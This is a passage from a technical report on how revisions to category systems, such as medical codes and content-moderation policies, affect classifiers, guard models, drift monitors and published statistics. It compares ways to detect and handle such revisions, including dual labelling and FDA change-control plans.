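Song and colleagues also built a test from 265 images, each combined with an average of seven or eight sets of rules. Their main measure, the Policy Shift Score, uses pairs of cases that share an image but have opposite correct verdicts. A model gets credit for a pair only if it judges both cases correctly, so random guessing would score about 25%.

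| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score | Policy Shift Score on unfamiliar policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 | 70.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 48.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 | 11.8 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B (a guard model) | 59.2 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (PolicyShiftGuard-7B before training) | 20.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
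| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The guard models score far below a coin toss because they usually give the same answer under both policies. F1 can hide this because about half of the correct answers are "block". A model that blocked every image would have an F1 of about 67 and a Policy Shift Score of zero, and GuardReasoner's scores are fairly close to those.

PolicyShiftGuard-7B's accuracy fell from 86% on the family of policies it trained on to 70% on unfamiliar ones, where Gemini 3 Flash Preview reached 78% and human reviewers 90%. It still led on the paired score on the unfamiliar policies. A platform that expects its next revision to resemble earlier ones might prefer the specialised model, while a larger general model could be safer for a new kind of rule. General models newer than those in the table may also do better.

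Bai and colleagues tested SingGuard on 2,000 examples, divided equally among four cases. "Default" means the label under the model's built-in policy, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Default label | Label under the supplied rules | Qwen3-VL-8B (a general model) | SingGuard, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.4 | 75.8 |
| Safe | Safe | 94.4 | 91.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 73.8 | 72.2 |
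| Safe | Unsafe | 38.0 | 57.0 |
| Average | | 64.7 | 74.2 |

The average rose by almost ten points, but only because SingGuard caught more content that the rules prohibited. SingGuard did slightly worse than the general model when the rules permitted something that the default policy banned. It also missed 43% of the content that only a new rule prohibited. SingGuard was right about 65% of the time on average across the two cases in which the label changed, compared with 50% for guessing.

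### New categories are an easier test

Shieldstral's much higher scores come from a different kind of test. Calvi and colleagues wrote 52 new, detailed categories, designed separately from the ones in training. Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, OpenAI's open model for custom policies, reached 94.1. The OpenAI model is nearly seven times as large and writes out its reasoning before answering, which makes it slower.

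This test applies the same question to different texts. For example, one text describes physical violence and another describes kidnapping, and the question for both is whether the text describes deliberate physical harm. This tests whether a model can apply an unfamiliar category, which matters after a split or an addition, but not whether it will reverse its verdict on the same text after a boundary move. The baseline score is also high, because "yes" is the correct answer for about 62% of the examples in the team's validation set, and a model that always output "yes" would have an F1 of about 77 there.

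The gaming company Roblox says one of its models adapts to unseen category systems. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, tested it on Roblox's policy, which has 25 categories, including unusual ones such as soliciting donations. The model scored an F1 of 79.6, while GPT-4o scored 66.3 and Llama Guard 3 scored 3.5.

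But the training data included about 174,000 examples that other language models had generated from the text of Roblox's policy. Without those examples the score was 20.3, so most of the performance on this benchmark came from training on the policy rather than reading it at run time. After a large revision, Roblox would probably have to generate new examples and train again. The model can generalise to some extent, since it performed well on several public benchmarks whose data it had not trained on.

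### When habit overrides the text

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested whether models relied on habit. They took content that violated a policy and deleted only the rule or rules it violated, so the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a guard model designed to follow user-written policies, returned that verdict only 36% of the time. Qwen3-4B, a general model half the size, returned it 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first.

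If a platform removed a rule, a specialised model like DynaGuard could mostly keep enforcing it. Li and colleagues think its training eroded its ability to reason about policies. When they rearranged the rules without changing their content, DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to an average of 74.2%, so moving a paragraph in a policy could change some verdicts.

Models can also mislabel harmful content when its category is missing from the list. Yu and colleagues removed half of the categories from several public and in-house lists and asked models whether harmful content fitted any of those that remained. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini tended to force the content into an existing category. Their F1 scores for spotting content that fitted none ranged from 15 to 57, while the larger ProGuard model scored between 57 and 68. If a platform retires a category, content that belonged there may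 be given neighbouring labels and raise their counts.

Reasoning before answering helps some models more than others. It raised Qwen3-4B's score on the deleted-rule test by 18 points. It raised SingGuard's average accuracy on changed rules only from 72.0% to 74.2%, and increased the time per item from 0.43 to 7.28 seconds. When SingGuard reasoned only if its first answer was uncertain, it kept nearly all of the gain and took 0.67 seconds per item. In Song and colleagues' experiments, models trained to reason did worse than models trained to answer immediately.

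### Retraining, editing cases or editing the text

| | Retrain the model | Edit the cases | Edit the policy text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work after a revision | New labels, training and redeployment | Finding and relabelling affected cases | Rewriting the policy and testing the result |
| What can go wrong | The old policy stays in force until the new model is ready | Missed cases keep voting under the old policy | The model ignores part of the change |
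| What an auditor can inspect | The training labels | The cases that voted, their reasons and their past labels | The rule the model cites, and sometimes its reasoning |

Editing the text is the fastest of the three and needs no new labels. It suits an urgent change that is easy to state, such as a ban on a new scam. It looks weaker for subtle boundaries. On the Xiaohongshu posts, the general model with the policy in its prompt scored about 46% after the revision, compared with 83% for CaseLaw. That gap probably exaggerates the weakness, because nobody tested SingGuard, Shieldstral or PolicyShiftGuard on those posts.

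Labeling is the main cost of the other two methods. Editing cases avoids retraining and redeploying a classifier, but the platform still has to pay moderators to relabel the cases, and it could use the same labels to retrain a classifier. Language models can reduce the human work. Nandwana and colleagues used them to write prompts and responses based on the policy and then to judge which responses broke the rules. This makes retraining cheaper, but any mistakes the judging models make in interpreting the new policy end up in the training data.

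Consistency is an advantage of the case library. Lu and colleagues ran the extraction step five times on 5,000 posts, and with NoteCap the five nearest cases never changed. With three general-purpose models instead, they changed for 8% to 23% of posts, depending on the model and on whether the posts were safe. A conventional fine-tuned classifier with fixed settings also gives repeatable results. But repeatability does not protect against a stale policy, because a library with outdated labels makes the same mistake every time.

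Precedents have an advantage in an audit because they produce the verdict. Someone appealing a decision could see which cases contributed to it, and the platform could check whether moderators had reviewed them since the revision. A model that reads the policy can cite a rule, as Li and colleagues train theirs to do. The citation helps a reviewer find the relevant clause but doesn't prove that the rule determined the verdict. An auditor can check by deleting the cited rule and running the model again. If the verdict stays the same and no other rule applies, the model wasn't following the text.

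## Detecting and handling a revision: what worked across the cases

Maintainers announced all seven real revisions in this table, and researchers designed the eighth for an experiment. "Label" means the revision changed the categories that people count or a model predicts. "Input" means it changed the categories a model takes as input.

| Case | Kind of revision | Side | Announced? | Timing | Dual-labelled data? | What went wrong |
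|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US disease counts, 2015 | Splits, merges and regrouping | Label | Yes | Abrupt, then years of learning | Not in the claims studied | Counts jumped in October |
| Sepsis models, 2015 | The same new codes | Input | Yes | Abrupt | No | One model fell almost to guessing |
| US causes of death, 1999 | Boundary moves and new selection rules | Label | Yes | Abrupt | Yes, for 1996 deaths | Pneumonia deaths appeared to plunge |
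| Pregnancy checkbox, 2003–2017 | New evidence for an old category | Label | Yes | Staggered by state | Partly | Maternal deaths appeared to soar |
| Mapillary street scenes, 2021 | Splits, merges and boundary moves | Label | Yes | Abrupt | Yes, 25,000 images | Old labels no longer matched the task |
| Llama Guard 3 | Code reuse | Label for the model, input for software that reads its codes | Yes | Abrupt, at each upgrade | Not needed | Old software would misread seven codes |
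| Meta's hateful conduct policy, 2025 | Boundary moves | Label | Yes | Abrupt, alongside looser enforcement | None published | Removals fell for unclear reasons |
| Xiaohongshu posts | Boundary move | Label | Experiment | Abrupt | Yes, 50,000 posts | A fine-tuned model lost 11 to 12 points |

In each case a notice gave the date of the revision, so nobody needed statistics to discover it. But a maintainer may not know which models, charts and alerts depend on its categories, and the engineers who run them may never read the notice. The easiest way to detect a revision is probably to list every category system a model depends on and name a person to read each maintainer's announcements. Statistical monitoring is a backup in case that person misses one.

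### Why drift monitors miss a label-side revision

A drift monitor compares recent data with older data and raises an alert when they differ. Correct answers usually arrive late or cost money, so many monitors track only the inputs, X, or the model's outputs, f(X).

If a revision changes only the labels, P(X) stays the same. A frozen model still gives each input the same output and confidence score, so the distributions of f(X) and of the confidence scores don't change either. In the headache clinic, charts of the inputs, outputs and confidence scores would all stay flat on the day the model's accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

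Lamaakal and colleagues prove that unlabelled images can't reveal a change in what the categories mean if the images have the same distribution either way. If a change and no change are equally likely beforehand, even the best test is wrong half the time, however many images it uses. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a practical check in two domains, where all of its label-free measures stayed at exactly zero when only the relation between inputs and outcomes changed.

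A monitor can still detect a revision indirectly. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that monitors that don't use labels can detect mixed drift, in which the inputs change along with the right answers. If doctors write longer notes because the new codes require more detail, a text monitor might raise an alert. But it would be detecting the longer notes, so it would miss a revision that didn't change how doctors write.

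### What DriftGuard would miss

Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, describe a recent monitoring system for models that classify comments as toxic or non-toxic. It has five kinds of monitor:

- **Text:** whether the mix of short character sequences has changed.
- **Identity attacks:** whether annotators find more attacks on people's identity.
- **Uncertainty:** whether the model is less sure of its answers.
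- **Predicted toxicity:** whether the model rates more comments as toxic, or rates comments as more toxic on average.
- **Missed toxicity:** whether toxic comments that the model passed make up a larger share of all comments.

Any one of the system's monitors can trigger an update. The team tested the system on later comments from the dataset the model had learned from. The text measure reached only 0.08, below its threshold of 0.30, so it would have missed the change on its own. But the share of comments with identity attacks rose by 3.25 percentage points, which triggered an update.

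The update trains the model on 800 labelled examples, chosen mainly from those it is likely to get wrong. In a harder test on hate speech people had written to fool classifiers, the update raised the share of toxic comments the model caught from 71% to 85%. Training on 800 randomly chosen examples, balanced between toxic and non-toxic, raised it to 82%, so most of the gain came from having new labelled data rather than from targeting likely errors.

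Neither test isolates a change in policy. The first used one dataset's labels throughout. The second took a model trained to recognise toxic comments and tested it on hate speech, a narrower category, but the comments changed as well. Xin and colleagues list policy changes among the features of real moderation that their tests leave out. Suppose a platform has 1,000 comments, of which 300 are toxic. The model catches 255 and misses 45, or 4.5% of all comments. The platform then revises its policy, and users go on posting the same things. The text, uncertainty and predicted toxicity monitors stay at zero. The result for missed toxicity depends on the direction of the revision:

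| Revision | Toxic comments missed | Change in share of all comments | Update triggered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform allows 100 of the 300, including 15 that the model missed | 30 | −1.5 points | No |
| The platform bans 100 more, and the model catches none of them | 145 | +10 points | Yes |

In the first row, the model now wrongly flags 85 permitted comments, but the monitor checks only for an increase in missed toxicity. DriftGuard would therefore probably miss a relaxation like Meta's. It would react to a new ban if the labels follow the new policy, and training on those labels might be the right response. But the engineers could spend days looking for a new kind of abuse when the cause was a change in their own rules.

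### Accuracy monitors and counts of unknown codes

Accuracy falls once people start labelling new items under the revised categories, but it would also fall if the model had deteriorated, and the size of the fall doesn't identify the cause. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which two different changes to the data increase a model's error by the same amount. Their method for attributing a change in error to its causes requires the analyst to know in advance which variables cause which.

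After a revision, an engineer can check whether the model has changed by scoring the same items against the old labels. In the headache clinic, the model would still get 90%, so it hasn't changed. The engineer can also check how many of the errors are on records whose label changed. In the clinic, these account for 212 of the 290 records the model gets wrong under the new categories.

An engineer who misreads the fall in accuracy as decay may retrain the model on all recent data. If those data span the changeover, similar records have contradictory labels, and the new model learns a mixture of both versions. The opposite mistake is to keep testing on a fixed set of items with the old labels, which would show 90% accuracy indefinitely.

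Small revisions are hard to detect even with fresh labels. *Available Guardrails* reports an experiment in which a monitor given 2,000 checks had only an 11.3% chance of detecting a 2.5% change in the relation between inputs and answers.

Revisions to a model's input codes are much easier to detect. A program can track the share of incoming codes that were absent from the training data. For a model trained on ICD-9-CM codes, that share would have jumped from almost nothing to almost 100% on 1 October 2015. A count of known codes that had stopped appearing would have shown the same break. Neither check requires a doctor to label anything. The program must count the codes before converting them into model inputs, because many pipelines turn an unknown code into a zero, the same value they give a patient without the disease.

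Counting unknown codes is less useful for the yearly updates, which affect few codes, and it doesn't detect reused codes such as Llama Guard's S9.

### Telling a revision from a real change

When the notice is missing, the best clue is that many detailed categories jump on the same date while broader totals barely move. The insurance claims showed this pattern in October 2015. A pandemic can also change many categories at once, but it should also change some broad totals.

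Analysts can put a number on this. Let $J_g$ be the jump in category g, and take all the categories within one broader group:

$$\text{net share} = \frac{\left|\sum_g J_g\right|}{\sum_g |J_g|}$$

Dividing the net change by the total movement gives a ratio near 0 if cases have only moved between categories and 1 if every category moved in the same direction. For the two payment categories for chronic diabetes, the jumps were +25.4 and −22.3 people per 10,000. The net change is 3.1 and the total movement is 47.7, so the ratio is 0.06, as one would expect from a revision.

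For the two categories of completed pregnancy, the jumps were −2.8 and +0.3, which gives 0.8. The grouper had dropped conditions such as breech presentation from the complicated pregnancy category, which made the change look like a real fall in complicated pregnancies. The check works only if the analyst counts every category the cases could have moved to, including "none of these". Meta's published removals have the same gap, since a post that becomes permitted disappears from the count.

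The pattern also depends on everyone switching together, so national figures would not show it for the pregnancy checkbox.

### How many items to label twice

These clues suggest that a revision occurred, but a dual-labelled sample can measure its effect. Suppose reviewers take 400 random items, label them under both versions and find that 80 of them, or 20%, have moved. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

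$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{400}} \approx 0.039$$

or about 4 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. American hospital coders needed about 37.5 minutes per inpatient record in the summer of 2016, so 400 records would take one coder 250 hours. A short social media post takes far less.

That is accurate enough for many purposes. If Meta had relabelled 400 random posts from the 5.8 million it removed from Facebook in late 2024, the margin of error would have been at most 5 percentage points, small enough to easily distinguish a policy under which 95% of the posts were still violations from one under which only 60% were.

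The same reviewers should apply both the old and the new definitions. Reviewers often disagree with archived labels even when they use the old definitions, so comparing their new labels with the archive would attribute some of that ordinary disagreement to the revision. The items should also date from close to the changeover, because the mix of items within a category can change, as it did for Alzheimer's deaths within two years.

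Random samples don't work for rare categories. At a prevalence of 0.08%, close to what Meta reported for bullying on Facebook in early 2025, 10,000 random items contain about eight examples. If two of the eight moved, the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 65%. Finding 400 examples at random would mean labelling half a million items.

The solution is to stratify, which means dividing the items into groups and sampling each group separately. Archived items already have old labels, so analysts can draw 400 from each old category that matters to them. They then weight the results by each category's size in the full archive.

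Old labels don't help find a rare new category hidden in a huge old one. Suppose a platform bans something that appears in 800 of a million posts it used to allow. A keyword search finds 10,000 suspicious posts, which include 600 of the 800. Reviewers label 5,000 posts from the search results and 5,000 from the rest:

| Group | Posts | Labelled | Examples found | Posts that each labelled post represents | Estimated total |
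|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 10,000 | 5,000 | 300 | 2 | 600 |
| Everything else | 990,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 198 | 198 |

The platform now has about 300 examples instead of eight, enough to test a model on the new category. The estimate of the total improves much less. Its standard error falls only from about 280 posts to about 200, because the estimate still depends heavily on whether reviewers happen to find zero, one or two examples among the posts the search missed. Labelling more of the search results would hardly reduce that error, but a better search would.

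### Comparing the responses

| Response | Evidence from the cases | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stamp every label and metric with its version | An S9 in a log is ambiguous without one | Cheap, but hard to add years later |
| Never reuse a code | Llama Guard 4 kept version 3's numbers | Only the maintainer can do it, and the list keeps growing |
| Convert with a crosswalk | One row would have preserved the meaning of heart rate at the Boston hospital | Can't divide a split category without weights or a second look |
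| Use coarser common categories | The broad chapters had no large jumps in the insurance claims | Loses detail, and a break remained in the Boston mortality models |
| Drop the revised feature | The sepsis network did better after 2015 without diagnosis codes | Works only for inputs, and only if they add little |
| Retrain | The iNaturalist models nearly matched full relabelling | New labels, testing and a delay |
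| Run both versions in parallel | Coding the 1996 deaths twice explained most of the apparent fall in pneumonia | Double the work during the overlap |
| Send affected cases to people | CaseLaw passes a post to a moderator when no precedent is close enough | Staff time, which can grow quickly |

Version stamps should come first because most of the other responses depend on them. An analyst can't choose the right crosswalk, or leave outdated precedents out of a vote, without knowing which version produced each label. The stamp should cover every layer of categories. In the insurance claims, a change in the payment grouper caused the jump in recorded heart attacks, so a stamp with only the ICD version would not have shown the cause.

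Reserving old codes takes the maintainer almost no effort and makes errors visible that would otherwise go unnoticed. Users can't impose this practice, so the best they can do is translate incoming codes into private identifiers that include the version, as the OHDSI vocabularies do.

Developers can consider dropping a feature before a revision arrives. For diagnosis codes, they can train a model with and without the codes and test both on later years. The codes had barely helped the sepsis network, so removing them risked little. A model that depends heavily on its codes needs a crosswalk or retraining.

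Running versions in parallel works best for label-side revisions, because the same records can receive both sets of labels. After an input-side revision, the old model can't run properly until someone translates the new codes back into the old ones. Medicare ran its payment models side by side over three years, which softened the effect on insurers but kept categories based on the old codes in use until 2026.

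Retraining takes less work if developers relabel only the records that the revision could have affected. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) gives the example of a rule that flags amounts above 5,000. If the threshold is lowered to 3,000, only the labels of records between the two figures can change. The size of an edit to the rule's text is a poor guide to how many records it affects, since a small edit can affect a large share of the data. A written policy on hate speech has no numeric threshold, so a platform has to search for affected posts and will miss some.

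A lighter alternative is to leave the classifier unchanged and correct its answers. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) adds a small layer that uses the classifier's internal activity to estimate how likely each answer is to conflict with the operator's policy. The layer then reverses the answers most likely to be wrong. In the paper's tests, it recovered up to 81% of the unsafe content that the classifiers had missed. The system falls back on retraining only when the correction doesn't succeed within a set number of labels. But the layer's estimates depend only on the content, so if the policy changes and the content doesn't, the layer will keep applying the old policy until someone trains it on new labels.

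Sending cases to people is the safest response at first, but it is also the hardest to sustain. *Available Guardrails* tested a system that answers only when it is confident enough. After a 5% change in the relation between inputs and answers, fresh labels restored its precision to 0.913, but the share of cases it answered fell by roughly half. After a 10% change, it stopped answering. If people review every case the system declines, a team that normally handles a few hundred a day could face thousands.

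For a label-side revision, a reasonable approach is to record which version each label uses, label a few hundred items under both versions, and choose a response based on how many changed category. If 1% changed, people can probably handle the affected cases while a crosswalk covers the rest. If 20% changed, the model needs new labels, an edited case library or a policy text that it has been shown to follow. For an input-side revision, a crosswalk is the natural first choice, followed by a check on the first weeks of new data.

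### What medical device regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves specific future changes in advance, so the manufacturer can make them without applying again.

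FDA's current guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. FDA's separate guidance for devices without AI, which could include software that applies fixed rules to diagnosis codes, was still a draft in September 2026, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

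The December 2024 version of the AI guidance has an appendix of questions for manufacturers, and several apply to a category revision. FDA asks whether the reference standard (the method for deciding the right answer) differs between the original authorisation and the update. It also asks what will trigger retraining, how users will see the version when they review an output, and whether the manufacturer can return a device to an earlier version.

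A manufacturer that retrains only when it observes drift could miss a label-side revision, for the reasons above. It could add a second trigger for retraining, such as the publication of a new code set. Returning to an earlier version of the model is of limited use because it doesn't restore the old categories.

Under the same version of the guidance, manufacturers are expected to compare an updated device with both the original and the most recent version. After a label-side revision, this comparison can mislead. Suppose a sepsis device originally detected 80% of cases, and the plan allows an update to fall at most three percentage points below that. Experts then redefine sepsis. The updated device detects 76% of cases under the new definition, so it appears to fail. But the original device detects only 70% under that definition, so the update is an improvement. The manufacturer can show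 this only by scoring both devices with the same labels.

Predetermined change control plans suit some revisions better than others. A manufacturer knows that ICD-10-CM changes every year, though not which codes will change, so a plan could specify how to map new codes and what test the result must pass. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, says in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) that plans can be efficient for changes that manufacturers make repeatedly.

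Larger revisions may not fit in a plan, because both regulators limit plans to changes within a device's original intended use. In one of FDA's examples, retraining unexpectedly enables a monitor to predict a patient's decline before it begins. Advertising that ability requires a new application because the plan didn't include it. A revision that adds a diagnosis for a device to report could presumably raise the same issue.

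Plans also cost money. IMDRF expects longer preparation and more complex reviews, and says revising an approved plan will probably require new approval. Some countries don't accept such plans at all.

FDA is considering more checks on products already on the market. In August 2026, it asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), FDA's discussion paper suggests periodic benchmarks, monitoring for declining performance, and having clinicians review a sample of outputs. The clinicians' reviews could reveal a label-side revision if they apply current definitions, but a benchmark with fixed answers would miss it unless somebody updates the answers. The discussion paper imposes no requirements.

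### When the body being measured writes the categories

Meta writes and enforces its rules on hateful conduct. It also publishes the share of views that go to content that breaks them, so it could lower that share by narrowing the rules. There is no public evidence that Meta rewrote its policy for this reason. But the published figures would look the same whatever its motive, so readers have to rely on Meta's explanation for the change.

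The other cases divide these roles differently. NCHS helped write the American coding rules and published the death counts, but a fall in pneumonia deaths doesn't make a statistics office look successful, and NCHS released the data needed to correct the trend. In Medicare Advantage, insurers submit the diagnoses but CMS decides which ones count towards payment, so insurers can't redraw the categories to earn more. CMS has a financial interest too, because it pays the insurers, and an insurer might object when CMS removes a code.

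An organisation that measures itself could commit in advance to labelling a sample under both the old and new rules at every revision and publishing both results. It could also publish separate figures for the rules that haven't changed. Medical device plans are a partial model, because an outside body reviews the test and the pass mark before the change takes place.

Self-reported dual labels would still be open to doubt, because a platform could choose an unrepresentative sample or its reviewers could interpret the old policy generously. An outside group would need to draw the sample itself and label at least part of it. Privacy is an obstacle, since the sample would include posts that the platform has removed. But 400 posts are much easier to share under a confidentiality agreement than millions, and 400 would probably be enough to estimate roughly how much of the fall in removals came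 from the new definition.
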